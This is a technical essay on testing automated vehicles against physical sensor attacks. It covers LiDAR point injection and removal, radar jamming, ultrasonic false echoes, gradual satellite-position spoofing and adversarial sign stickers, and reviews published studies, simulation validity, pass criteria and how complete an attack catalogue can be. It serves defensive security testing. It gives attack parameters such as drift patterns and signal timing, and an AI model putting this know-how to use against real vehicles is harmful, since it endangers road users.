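Yan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, jammed the 76–77 GHz radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the object ahead vanished from the car's display. This supports an entry for object removal, but a test on a stationary car gives no speed range for that entry, and the display does not show how an ADS would brake. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2024), in *MadRadar*, presented a method that estimates an unfamiliar radar's settings during the attack. It can make the radar detect false objects, miss real ones or misplace them, so an entry can no longer list advance knowledge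 of the radar's settings as a requirement for the attacker.

Sound travels at about 343 m/s, so an ultrasonic sensor receives the echo from a wall 1 m away after 5.8 milliseconds. A false echo that arrives 2 milliseconds earlier makes the wall appear 34 cm closer. The main parameters are the sound's timing, frequency, direction, duration and loudness at the sensor. In the same Tesla experiments, noise hid obstacles and false echoes changed the distances on the display. Sound-absorbing foam around an object also hid it, without any transmitter. The base scenario should be parking or a slow manoeuvre, at perhaps 1–10 km/h.

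### False satellite positions

Satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so an attacker can shift the position a receiver calculates by transmitting slightly stronger imitations. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, consider satellite spoofing more mature than spoofing of other sensors.

A sudden 50 m jump in position is easy to detect, because no car moves that far between two measurements. A test therefore also needs a gradual shift, specified by its direction, starting size, growth and duration. The strength of the false signals relative to the real ones determines whether the receiver accepts them.

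In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied localisation software that combines satellite positions with LiDAR and motion sensors. They applied simulated spoofing to recorded drives. The attack shifted the satellite position sideways by a constant amount until the software was relying heavily on that position, then increased the shift exponentially. With the best settings, it moved the vehicle off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. Sensor fusion did not reliably protect the vehicle in this case, and a ten-second test would probably have missed the problem.

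Transmitting false satellite signals outdoors can disturb other receivers and is illegal in many countries without permission. A tester can instead feed the signals into the receiver by cable or work in a shielded hall. Neither method is convenient for a test at full speed, so the tester may have to replace the receiver's output with false positions during the drive. This leaves any defence inside the receiver untested.

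### Specifying the signal or its effect

For every sensor, an entry can specify either the signal that reaches it or the false perception that results, and the two specifications test different things.

When an entry specifies the attack signal, the sensor's defences count towards the result, so the vehicle passes if fingerprinting rejects the false pulses. However, fixed signal values can make the test trivial for some products. The OS1-32 showed only 28 false points, mainly because the team had no laser at its wavelength, so the result is little evidence of how it would resist an attacker who had one. The entry should therefore define the signal relative to the sensor, for example as pulses in the LiDAR's own wavelength band with twice the strength of the real echo. The test report should state the exact wavelength.

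An effect specification states, for instance, that a pedestrian is missing from the LiDAR data while the vehicle approaches from 60 to 20 m. This applies to any LiDAR and makes results comparable. It also covers several attack methods because, as Xu and colleagues note, a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in the right place can all produce the same false points. However, the test assumes the attack has already succeeded, so a manufacturer that invested in a better sensor would gain no advantage in the test.

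Some defences also need information that an effect specification leaves out. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the points left by high-frequency removal as statistically indistinguishable from real ones, and uses the sensor's full light signal to recover the scene. This defence cannot work in a test that alters only the finished point cloud. Sato and colleagues expect that an ADS could easily recognise the random pattern as a whole, which is compatible with the 2026 paper because software may notice an attack without knowing which points to trust. A test with altered points can check whether the ADS slows down once it notices the attack.

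An entry has to specify the timing of the attack's effect and the role of the other sensors. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that hiding an object from LiDAR leads to a collision only when the object stays hidden continuously and at close range, and the ADS gives LiDAR more weight than its other sensors. Deleting a pedestrian from a single scan, or from the combined list of objects, would not reproduce these conditions.

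It is better for the entry to specify both the signal and its effect, and for the tester to use them in sequence. The tester first applies the signal to the sensor on a test bench and records which points or objects change and for how long. The vehicle test then reproduces this effect with a safety margin. If the bench test hides a pedestrian for 1.5 seconds, the vehicle test might hide one for 2 seconds. At 60 km/h, the vehicle travels about 8 m in the extra half second.

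A sensor that completely resists the signal should still undergo a short version of the effect test, because the entry's signal range reflects what attackers could do when the maintainers wrote it. Attacks can improve quickly. Only about a year after researchers found that fingerprinting greatly weakened high-frequency removal, a new version of the attack removed nearly all the points.

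## Running the tests and judging the results

Even when an entry specifies the signal, its effect and the base scenario, the tester still has to decide how many runs to make, whether to use a simulator or a track, and which results count as failures. A study of a driverless shuttle in Tallinn is a useful example because the researchers published results for each test case with and without an attack.

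### Overtaking without an attack

Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology for Autonomous Driving Algorithms*, tested the iseAuto, a low-speed shuttle developed at Tallinn University of Technology. The shuttle uses four LiDARs and an early version of the Autoware driving software, with OpenPlanner as the path planner. The team built a digital twin of the shuttle, with the same dimensions and sensor positions, and another of the place where it operates. They ran both in the CARLA simulator.

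In the base scenario, the shuttle drives at up to 6 m/s (22 km/h) and overtakes a slower car. The team varied the car's speed and its initial distance from the shuttle. In a trial, they ran 50 combinations six times each, which took 8.3 hours at about 100 seconds per run. The shuttle could not overtake safely at car speeds above 2.5 m/s and distances above 25 m, so the team kept five speeds from 1 to 2.5 m/s and three distances (15, 20 and 25 m). They then ran each of the 15 combinations 50 times. At the same pace, these 750 runs would take almost 21 hours.

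| Outcome without an attack | Share of the 750 runs |
|---|---|
| Successful overtaking | 43.9% |
| Collision | 20.4% |
| Less than 0.5 m from the other car | 17.3% |
| Emergency braking in the passing lane | 8.0% |
| Emergency braking in the driving lane | 4.0% |
| Not finished within 40 seconds | 6.4% |

The failures add up to 56.1%. The figure of 66.1% in the paper's text must be an error, because successes and failures would then total more than 100%.

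The shuttle therefore failed in more than half of the base runs, which involved no attack. The team attributed the collisions and near misses mainly to the planner, which did not predict the other car's movement well enough. They traced the emergency braking to perception. The shuttle's body tilts in turns, so some LiDAR points from the ground get past the filter meant to remove them, and these points look like an obstacle. Without the base runs, a tester might have blamed a spoofing attack for both problems.

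Results also varied between runs of the same case. The most reliable case, with the car 15 m ahead at 2.1 m/s, succeeded in 43 of 50 runs. A tester who ran it once would have had a 14% chance of recording a failure.

### Nine combinations instead of 81

In the attack, a simulated device at the left-hand roadside adds false points to the shuttle's LiDAR data as the shuttle overtakes. The team varied the number of points, the rate at which the device sends them, the duration, and the location, meaning the distance between the shuttle and the other car when the attack starts. The paper gives three values for each parameter but no units, which are presumably hertz for the rate, seconds for the duration and metres for the location.

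Four parameters with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Testing each 50 times would take 4,050 runs, or about 112 hours, for a single base case. Malayjerdi and colleagues used a Taguchi design, a standard experimental plan, to select nine of the 81 combinations. The last two columns of the table show their results for the most reliable base case.

| No. | False points | Rate | Duration | Location | Collisions | Successes |
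|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 54% | 18% |
| 2 | 50 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 38% | 10% |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 30% | 14% |
| 4 | 150 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 150 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 26% | 36% |
| 6 | 150 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4% | 82% |
| 7 | 300 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 32% | 34% |
| 8 | 300 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 50% | 16% |
| 9 | 300 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 16% |

The nine combinations include every pair of values exactly once. Four parameters form six pairs of parameters, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each combination contains six pairs of values, so nine combinations can include at most 54 different pairs. For instance, 300 points occur once with each rate, once with each duration and once with each location.

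Any three of the parameters have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 triples of values, but nine combinations can contain only nine of them. One of the missing triples is 300 points at a rate of 10 for a duration of 9, so the attack with the most points, the highest rate and the longest duration never ran at any location.

The design saves time by assuming that the parameters act more or less independently. An attacker would look for parameters that reinforce each other, but testers cannot reliably detect such a combination from the nine results, because each pair of values occurs with only one value of each remaining parameter.

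### The effect of the false points

In the most reliable case, the attack raised the collision rate from 4% to an average of 34% and cut the success rate from 86% to 28%. The perception software grouped the false points into an obstacle on the left. The planner then rejected the paths on that side, and the shuttle cut in to the right, often hitting the car it was overtaking or coming too close to it.

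Combination 6 hardly differed from the runs without an attack. None of its values explains this alone. For example, combinations 1 and 8 had the same short duration, but the shuttle succeeded in fewer than a fifth of those runs. Either the four values together make a weak attack, or something prevented the attack from working in the 50 runs of combination 6. To find out, a tester could check the recorded LiDAR data for the false points and then change one parameter at a time. Each of the four parameters has two other values, so this would add eight combinations, none of which is in the table. At 50 runs each, the 400 runs would take about 11 hours.

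The team concluded that the number of points and the location influence the collision rate. The average rate is 41% with 50 points, 18% with 150 and 44% with 300, which suggests that adding points does not always raise it. Leaving out combination 6 raises the average for 150 points only to 25%. A catalogue entry should therefore not list the highest number of points as the worst case without further runs.

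A search that uses earlier results to choose the next runs would suit attacks better than a fixed plan. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025), a thesis that builds on the shuttle study, includes a tool that varies the traffic scenario in one stage and the sensor data in another. Such a search could start from the most harmful of the nine combinations.

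The team also attacked the least reliable case, in which the car starts 20 m ahead at 1 m/s and the shuttle succeeds only 10% of the time even without an attack. For the three combinations with 300 points, the published results are 0% for every outcome, which cannot be correct because the outcomes should add up to 100%. The paper includes these zeros in its averages and gets a collision rate of 14.7%. That would mean the attack made the shuttle safer, since it collided in 18% of the runs without one. The six usable combinations average 22% collisions and 7% successes, close to the results without an attack. An attack can do little to worsen the results when the vehicle already fails nearly every time, so a tester should choose base scenarios that the vehicle handles reliably.

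In the simulator, code added the false points to the LiDAR data without a laser, so the results apply only if an attacker has already spoofed the shuttle's LiDAR.

The road tests are too few to confirm the simulation. The team used a private road and parked the other car, because a moving one would have been too dangerous. In two runs without an attack, the shuttle overtook successfully once and came within 0.42 m of the car once. In two runs with the attack, it succeeded once and came within 0.38 m once. After the team adjusted the angle of the false points, the shuttle came within 0.32 m in a single run. The two runs without an attack differed by at least 8 cm, so the 10 cm drop from 0.42 m to 0.32 m could be chance. The paper does not describe how the false points entered the real shuttle's data.

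### Replaying a track test in simulated traffic

VALU3S, a European research project, proposed a way to test a real vehicle under attack without putting other road users at risk. VALU3S's *Assessment of cybersecurity-informed safety* describes a procedure for independent testers who do not know how the vehicle works inside:

1. The testers identify the type of driving function, such as automated lane keeping, so that they can compare products from several manufacturers.
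2. They choose attacks that suit this function and the vehicle's sensors.
3. They attack the vehicle on a test track and record what it does afterwards.
4. They replay this behaviour in a simulator with critical traffic and check whether the vehicle still meets the safety criteria.
5. They assess the coverage and add tests if necessary.

This setup has an advantage over the Tallinn simulation because a real sensor receives a real signal. The simulator only has to reproduce how vehicles move, which is much easier than reproducing how a LiDAR responds to a laser.

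In an invented example, false LiDAR points make a car on an empty track brake from 25 m/s (90 km/h) to 13 m/s within two seconds. The testers then replay this braking with a second car behind, travelling at the same initial speed. If the second driver brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 12 m/s × 1.5 s = 18 m. With an initial gap of 25 m, the cars end up 7 m apart, but with 15 m they collide. The testers can combine one recording with hundreds of gaps, speeds and reaction times, so they need to attack the car only a few times.

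However, a replayed vehicle cannot react to the simulated traffic. If the real ADS had detected a car close behind, it might have braked more gently. This hardly matters for a two-second braking manoeuvre, but it would matter a great deal for the Tallinn shuttle, which adjusts its path to the other car throughout the overtaking. For long manoeuvres, the driving software has to run inside the simulation so that it can respond to the traffic.

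The description includes no results from a demonstration, and VALU3S acknowledges two gaps. The simulation has not been shown to be valid, and there is no method yet for recording the vehicle's behaviour in a form useful to the simulation. The record would need at least the vehicle's position, direction and speed over time, and the moment the attack began, which a tester needs to place the other traffic correctly. The procedure is a sensible plan for a laboratory to try, but there is no evidence yet that it finds the dangerous cases.

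### Whether a simulator can be trusted for attacks

Simulated sensors can make an attack look too strong or too weak. Annex F of JAMA's framework gives guidelines for validating them. The tester first compares the simulator with real sensors in good conditions, then adds disturbances such as fog. If the results differ only after the tester adds fog, the simulated fog is probably at fault. If the tester started with fog, it would be unclear whether the simulated fog or the sensor model caused the difference.

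For a LiDAR, the comparison starts with a standard reflector and covers direction, distance, reflection strength and detection probability. The tester then measures a parked car, including the number of points it produces, and approaches it to check that these values change correctly. Simple traffic situations follow, such as a cut-in. JAMA treats the annex as reference material and its numerical values as not definitive, so the annex provides a procedure for checking simulators more than pass criteria.

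The annex covers accidental disturbances, but the same order would work for an attack. A tester could first validate the scan of a car without an attack, then aim a real laser at the LiDAR on a bench and compare the number, spread and distance of the false points with the simulated ones. The tester cannot learn from the attack-free measurements alone how the LiDAR behaves when a real echo and a false pulse arrive together, because a reflector never sends a competing signal.

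Simulations of camera blinding also need to model how the camera adjusts its exposure and gain. In JAMA's model of an overexposed camera, a pixel's value depends on scene brightness multiplied by exposure time and gain, among other factors. The camera sets exposure and gain from the average brightness of the previous image. If a lamp makes the camera cut the product of exposure time and gain to a tenth, a pedestrian's pixel value might drop from 100 to 10. A simulator with a fixed exposure would show a white patch around the lamp but leave the pedestrian clearly visible, so the ADS would pass the test too easily.

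A Japanese consortium has run many checks of this kind on its simulator, the Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP). DIVP's *令和7年度「無人自動運転等のCASE対応に向けた実証・支援事業（仮想空間での自動運転安全性評価環境の構築）」_2025年度成果報告* (2026) describes 88 items for assessing the simulator's credibility. Eight compare a sensor model with known sensor performance, 22 concern physical effects written as equations, and 35 use realistic scenes. The consortium classed the other 23 as outside the assessment. The items include rain, night lighting, dark materials and interference between radars, but not deliberate attacks.

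Even simulations of accidental false points are hard to validate. The DIVP consortium measured the points that a LiDAR reports in artificial fog and adjusted its model until the number and position of the simulated points followed the same trend. The simulated and measured curves still differ visibly, but DIVP considers the match good enough, partly because the visibility in the fog was unstable and the team had to correct the measurements by hand. A matching trend may be enough for weather, but an attack's success often depends on a threshold. If the perception software detects a car from 60 points but not from 40, a modest error in the number of simulated points can reverse the test result.

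Speeding up a simulator can also weaken an attack. DIVP can render an image at 1448 × 938 pixels and enlarge it to 2896 × 1876, so it computes only a quarter of the pixels. It can also render the areas around important objects more thoroughly than the rest. Together, these methods cut rendering time by 70–90%. This is useful for simulating ordinary traffic, but enlarging an image could blur a calculated sticker pattern until it no longer works. A tester should render at least some images at full resolution and compare the results.

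DIVP also splits the evaluation into two stages, which suits attacks. The first stage simulates the sensors in physical detail and measures what the perception software detects, without letting the vehicle react. The second drives the vehicle through simulated traffic and degrades its object data to match those measurements. For an attack, the bench test proposed for sensor spoofing could replace the first stage.

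*Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, a short conference poster by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, comes close to this approach. They connected a newer version of Autoware to the simulator AWSIM and removed points from the simulated LiDAR data before it reached the driving software. They took the share of points to remove in each scan from earlier experiments with a real laser and a moving car. The strength of the simulated attack is therefore based on measurements, but these apply only to the sensors and conditions of those experiments.

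*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects simulation and real vehicles more directly. Its platform builds on CARLA and includes 23 digital attacks and ten physical ones, which apply misleading patterns to objects. A tester can begin with software alone, add real hardware and then link the simulation to a real vehicle. It supports two small laboratory vehicles and several production cars, including the Tesla Model 3. The platform can also record how often a human driver takes over, which is useful for testing driver assistance but not an ADS that has no driver.

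The three-page paper describes the platform but does not report how often simulated and physical tests agree, so it does not show that the simulated tests are accurate. A useful validation would run the same attack at several strengths in both kinds of test and count how often the vehicle passes one and fails the other. Until somebody publishes such figures, simulation is most reliable for studying what a vehicle does after its perception has failed and for choosing which cases to run on a track.

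### When a fooled detector does not lead to a violation

Tests of perception alone can exaggerate the danger of an attack. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a study that preceded the tests on four production cars, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined five combinations of a detector and a published attack that hides stop signs. They printed the altered signs at full size, set them up beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range.

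The team then simulated a vehicle with tracking, planning and control software. At each distance, the simulator randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rate. The vehicle approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40–56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed. It never crossed the stop line, with or without an attack, although the five attacks averaged a success rate of about 45% against the detectors.

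Distance explains most of the difference. At 30 mph, the vehicle needs about 15 m to stop. One attack worked well far from the sign, but at 15–20 m the detector found the sign in 90.4% of the images. The tracking software stored it, and the vehicle stopped in time. An average over all distances gives equal weight to an error at 40 m and an error just before the vehicle must brake, even though the vehicle has plenty of time to correct the first.

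The highest success rate, 71.2%, is even less impressive because the same detector also missed every clean sign beyond 20 m. The rate is the average share of altered signs missed over the nine ranges, and the same average for the clean sign, calculated from the detector's published results, is 66.4%. The stickers therefore added only about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 m the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

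Even thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The simulator also deleted each detection independently of the others. As in the formula for stored signs, this simplification probably understates how often a real sticker works.

Above all, the result applies to attacks designed to fool a detector. Wang and colleagues developed another method that accounts for the sign's apparent size during the approach, the car's braking distance and how the rest of the software works. It raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. A vehicle that resists the older patterns may therefore still fail against a pattern designed for the stretch of road where detection matters.

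### When a correct detector does not prevent a crash

A vehicle can be unsafe even when one of its sensors works. In a simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, an attacker removed the LiDAR points of a parked car. The vehicle hit the car in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five runs with each of two set-ups that combined LiDAR and camera.

The crash can still happen even if the camera correctly detects the parked car. This version of Autoware groups LiDAR points into possible objects and accepts a group only if it overlaps enough with something the camera has detected. When the LiDAR points are missing, there is no group to check, so the camera's detection has no effect. The other detection software also depends on LiDAR points.

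A test of the camera alone would have given a perfect result in this situation, and a list of the vehicle's sensors would have suggested protection that the vehicle lacked. The finding covers one program and one kind of attack, and another ADS might report an obstacle that only the camera detects. With five collisions in five runs, the true collision rate is at least 55% at 95% confidence. The poster gives no collision rate without the attack, so a laboratory that repeats the test should also run it without the attack.

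Component tests are still useful for finding promising attacks and locating the cause of a failure, but their results, good or bad, should not decide whether the vehicle passes a catalogue entry.

### Criteria for passing

The simplest criterion is that the vehicle does not collide with anything, but this misses failures such as braking at full force on an empty road or drifting across an empty lane. The limits below are proposals for a passenger car and would need adjustment for each catalogue entry.

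| Criterion | What the tester measures | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Contact with any real object or person | None |
| Sufficient distance | Smallest distance and time to a possible collision | 0.5 m when manoeuvring; 1.5 s at road speed |
| No needless hard braking | Deceleration when nothing real requires it | 3 m/s² |
| Bounded deviation | Sideways distance from the path in the base run | 0.3 m, and no wheel across the lane line |
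| Compliance with traffic rules | Speed, stop lines and right of way | The real rules, whatever the altered sign seems to show |

The distance limit should be paired with a time limit. The Tallinn team's 0.5 m is reasonable for a slow shuttle, but a car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 0.02 seconds. DIVP likewise uses a measure called safety cushion time to judge the margin remaining before an accident.

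A vehicle can deviate from the base run and still be safe. For example, if it detects the attack and slows down gently, it may take longer than usual. The deviation limit should therefore apply to the vehicle's position in the lane, and the entry should separately define acceptable reactions, such as a controlled stop. An overtaking vehicle needs a different limit, because two safe runs can follow quite different paths.

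The tester should record every violation in a run. In the Tallinn results, each run has one outcome, so a shuttle that came too close and then collided counts only once. The order of the violations can help engineers find the cause, and the attack cannot have caused a violation that began before it.

Each attack run needs a matching base run with the same starting positions, traffic and, in a simulator, the same random numbers. The comparison then has four possible results:

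| Without the attack | With the attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria | Meets the criteria | Pass, if the recorded data show that the attack took place |
| Meets the criteria | Violates them | Fail |
| Violates them | Violates them | Fault in ordinary driving; no conclusion about the attack |
| Violates them | Meets the criteria | No conclusion; repeat both runs |

Because behaviour varies between runs, comparing one run with an attack to one without is weak evidence. Even a rise from two collisions in 50 runs without an attack to four in 50 with one could easily be chance. In Tallinn, the first combination of attack parameters led to 27 collisions in 50 runs, compared with two without an attack, which chance can't plausibly explain.

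A catalogue should require the vehicle to pass the base scenario reliably and should set an absolute limit on failures under attack. A vehicle that crashed in 90% of base runs and 92% of attack runs would seem almost immune to the attack if testers considered only the difference between the two crash rates. If they considered only the attack runs, it would fail for the wrong reason, and its engineers might spend months on a spoofing defence when the path planner needed the work.

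## How complete a catalogue can be

A vehicle that passes every test in a catalogue has resisted the attacks listed there, but how strongly this shows that it can resist attacks in general depends on which ones the catalogue omits. People who call a catalogue complete may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds are listed | No kind of attack that matters is missing | A proof that no other kind can exist, or a long and varied search that found none |
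| The ranges are wide enough | No attacker can go beyond the listed values | Limits on what the equipment can do or on what the sensor can register |
| The combinations are tested | The laboratory has run every relevant combination of listed values | A count of the combinations and of the runs |
| The remainder is known | Somebody has estimated the share of attacks still missing | A representative sample of attacks |

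Only the claim about combinations concerns coverage in the strict sense, and a laboratory can prove it from its own records. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) calculate coverage by dividing the number of scenario classes a vehicle has encountered by the number that are possible. In their example, a car turns left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses the road. Each of these three features can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 classes, so one drive covers 12.5% of them. The method can also list the seven missing classes. Each additional independent feature doubles the number of classes, so 20 features give more than a million.

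To calculate coverage for an attack entry, the tester first has to divide each of its parameter ranges into steps. Smaller steps lower the percentage for the same runs, so a coverage figure means little without the step sizes. Attackers can also combine two attacks, and 20 entries form 190 pairs. Above all, coverage depends on which attacks the catalogue includes. If its only entry is tape on a speed-limit sign, a vehicle could reach 100% coverage without being tested against any other attack.

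A catalogue can list the right kinds of attack and still be wrong about their ranges. One written in 2019 could have included the injection of false LiDAR points, but by 2023 its range for that attack would have been about a hundred times too narrow.

For ordinary traffic, JAMA derives ranges from recorded vehicle trajectories. It estimates how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs and treats those above a threshold probability as reasonably foreseeable. Nobody has such a distribution for attackers' lasers, so the upper limit of an attack range is usually an assumption about the attacker's budget and should be identified as one in the entry. A few ranges have a natural limit. For example, an attacker cannot remove more than 100% of the points a LiDAR measures.

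### The argument from physics

JAMA's framework offers the best starting point for claiming that all kinds are listed. JAMA points out that a database built from recorded traffic and accidents depends on how much data people have collected, and cannot guarantee coverage of future events. It derives its scenarios from physics instead, and describes the resulting set as finite and "systematically comprehensive". JAMA makes this claim about driving in general and does not extend it to deliberate attacks. Someone who wanted to extend it could argue as follows:

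1. Each sensor measures a known physical quantity, such as visible light or radio waves.
2. Such a measurement can go wrong in only a few ways.
3. Every physical attack makes a measurement go wrong in one of these ways.
4. A catalogue with an entry for each way, and with wide enough ranges, therefore covers every attack.

Engineers understand well how a camera responds to light, but a sensor's circuits, housing and sometimes moving parts also respond to influences it is not supposed to measure. A list of attacks based on light alone would omit electromagnetic interference that disturbs a LiDAR's receiving circuit and sound that shakes a camera's image stabiliser. The compiler could instead go through every component and every form of energy that might affect it. That list would be longer but still finite. However, compiling it requires detailed knowledge of each product, which a scenario-based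 analysis is meant to do without.

How many ways a measurement can go wrong depends on how broadly the compiler defines each one. The signal matrices separate a weak signal from added noise and from an unwanted signal. With timing errors added, it is hard to think of a disturbance that fits none of these classes, mainly because the classes are so general. "A false signal reaches the LiDAR" covers both 60 scattered points and a realistic lorry made of false points, and a tester who has tried one knows little about the other. Dividing this class by the shape, movement and timing of the false points makes the tests more informative, but new attacks can then add entries to the list. The false wall that moves from scan to scan, for example, dates only from 2026.

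Stickers calculated to make a learned classifier misread a road sign contradict the premise that every attack makes a measurement go wrong, because the camera records them correctly. The stickers do change the light leaving the sign, but a tester cannot tell harmful patterns from harmless ones by measuring them.

Suppose a sticker has 10 × 10 squares, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such stickers, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 40 million billion years. The set is finite, as the argument requires, but too large to use as a catalogue of tests. ISO leaves such weaknesses to the system-based analysis, and a catalogue based on the physics alone would miss them.

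The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a vehicle that resists each attack separately will resist them together. For example, a vehicle might pass a test in which an attacker blinds its camera, stopping for a pedestrian because its LiDAR detects them. It might also pass a test in which a laser hides the pedestrian from the LiDAR, because the camera detects the pedestrian. If both attacks happen at once, the vehicle may have only its radar left, and radar echoes from people are weak.

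Physics therefore gives a good checklist for attacks that weaken, flood or imitate a sensor's signal, and an empty row shows where a catalogue may be missing an entry. But physics cannot show that a catalogue is complete for attacks on learned software, attacks through unexpected channels into the hardware or combinations of attacks.

### Testing bounded effects instead of attacks

A better way to defend completeness is to list the errors that can reach the driving software, whatever caused them. JAMA's camera matrices include three: a missing object, a false object, and a wrong position or speed. If each of five kinds of sensor either works correctly or shows one of these errors, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 combinations with at least one error. A simulator can run all of them for one base scenario in a reasonable time.

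The tester also has to limit the size and duration of each error, for example to a pedestrian who is missing for up to two seconds or a position that is wrong by up to 1 m. A vehicle that stays safe under all errors within these limits is safe, in the tested traffic situations, against every attack that causes only such errors, whether the attacker uses a laser, a sticker or a method that nobody has invented yet. This makes the objections about classifiers and unexpected channels much weaker, and the test includes the combinations of sensors.

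The tester loses any assurance that real attacks will stay within the limits, because an unknown attack could be worse than those in published experiments. In those experiments, a laser hid parked cars from a detector for more than ten seconds, and simulated satellite spoofing took up to two minutes to push a vehicle off the road.

Wider limits would not solve this. Suppose a vehicle at 60 km/h can first detect a pedestrian 80 m ahead. With one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 40 m to stop, so it can fail to detect the pedestrian for the first 40 m, or 2.4 seconds. If all its sensors lose the pedestrian for three seconds, it cannot stop in time, however good its software is. A test that allowed three-second attacks would fail every vehicle at that speed. The limits therefore end up reflecting what a well-designed vehicle can withstand, which may be much less than what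 an attacker can do.

Some attacks also fit badly into a list of errors. The three errors do not include a delay of half a second or a position error that grows slowly enough to look like ordinary drift. The tester can add both, but needing to add them suggests that the list of errors was not complete either. The method does not cover attacks in which the vehicle perceives everything correctly and still makes a dangerous decision.

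A catalogue still needs individual attack entries, partly because they provide evidence for the limits. If the limit is two seconds and a new attack hides a pedestrian for four, the maintainers know that the limit is wrong and that they need to recheck every pass based on it.

### What a check against accident records can show

A list derived from theory should be compared with events that its authors did not choose. In Annex D of its framework, JAMA compares its traffic scenarios with accident records from three countries.

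The German record, GIDAS, sorts accidents by code. JAMA looked for a scenario to match each of the 78 codes that occur on controlled-access highways. These codes cover 7,567 accidents.

| Result for the German data | Codes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a JAMA scenario | 33 | 6,787 (90%) |
| Involves road features missing from the Japanese road rules | 8 | 49 (0.6%) |
| Outside the method, mostly illegal driving | 37 | 731 (10%) |

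JAMA gives the share of the 49 accidents as 0.006%, which must be an error, since 49 of 7,567 is about 0.65%. JAMA learned from these accidents that a list based on one country's road design omits features of another's.

The scenarios match 90% of the accidents but only 42% of the codes. For ordinary traffic, the higher figure is a fair summary, because common accidents matter more. An attacker can choose a rare situation, so the share of kinds covered would be more relevant for an attack catalogue. The American comparison gives only the share of kinds. JAMA's scenarios cover six of the 16 categories of highway accident defined by the US road safety agency NHTSA. The other ten mainly involve illegal behaviour or events that JAMA considers unpreventable.

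The Japanese result looks much better. JAMA analysed 633,639 accidents from 2018 and 2019 and derived about a million scenes from the collisions between vehicles. There are more scenes than accidents because an automated vehicle could take the place of either party. The framework covers 99.89% of the scenes. The 1,136 uncovered scenes are exactly those in which the record gives the other vehicle's behaviour as "other". Any scene with a usable description fits somewhere, because the scenario classes are as broad as "going straight" and "turning". The figure therefore shows that the classes leave no obvious gap, but not that the tests within each class resemble the accidents. Broad effect classes for attacks would probably score similarly high for the same reason.

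There seems to be no comparable public record of attacks. Police investigate accidents, but an attack that fails or only makes a car brake on an empty road doesn't cause one. If a car brakes for a projected pedestrian and a lorry hits it, the report will probably describe a rear-end collision, because the attacker will have switched off the projector by then. JAMA notes that public driving data consist mainly of images and trajectories and often lack the causes of perception errors, which an investigator would need to recognise an attack. Manufacturers may have better data but little reason to publish them. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore poor evidence that attacks are rare, and it leaves no independent record to compare the catalogue with.

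Maintainers could partly test a catalogue's completeness by compiling a trial version from attacks published up to, say, 2021 and checking how many later attacks fit it. The 2025 attacks on moving cars would fit an existing kind but exceed its ranges, while electromagnetic interference with a LiDAR would probably need a new entry. The test would distinguish missing kinds from ranges that are too narrow and show how quickly each problem arises. However, it would cover only published attacks, and the compilers would have to ignore what they know about the later ones, which is difficult.

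### Statistical estimates of what is missing

For ordinary traffic, researchers can estimate whether a list of scenario types is complete. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a collector must buy before the album is probably full. Each scenario type is a different sticker, and each recorded scenario is a purchase.

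The calculation starts with the share of each known type in the driving data. The researchers then add a hypothetical unseen type, give it a small probability and scale the others down so that the total remains 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. This gives the number of recordings needed to see every type in, for example, 95% of the repetitions. If the real data contain more recordings than this and no new type has turned up, the researchers consider the list complete and stop collecting.

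When the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, a short formula gives nearly the same answer. A type with probability p is absent from n independent recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. For p = 0.001 that is about 3,000 recordings, and Hauer and colleagues obtained 2,991 to 3,063 in three of their four examples. For p = 0.0001, the same three examples needed about 30,000. The fourth needed about 46,000 even for p = 0.001, because some of its known types had a probability of only 0.0001.

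In this method, a catalogue is "complete" if it is unlikely to be missing a type more common than p. That judgement depends on independent recordings, constant probabilities and data from everywhere the vehicle will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn, for instance, against collecting data on only one straight stretch of highway.

The method would need far more attack records than exist. The survey by Chi and colleagues covers 51 published attacks. Even if these were a random sample and no new kind of attack had appeared for a long time, 51 records would only be enough to rule out missing kinds that make up more than about 6% of all attacks.

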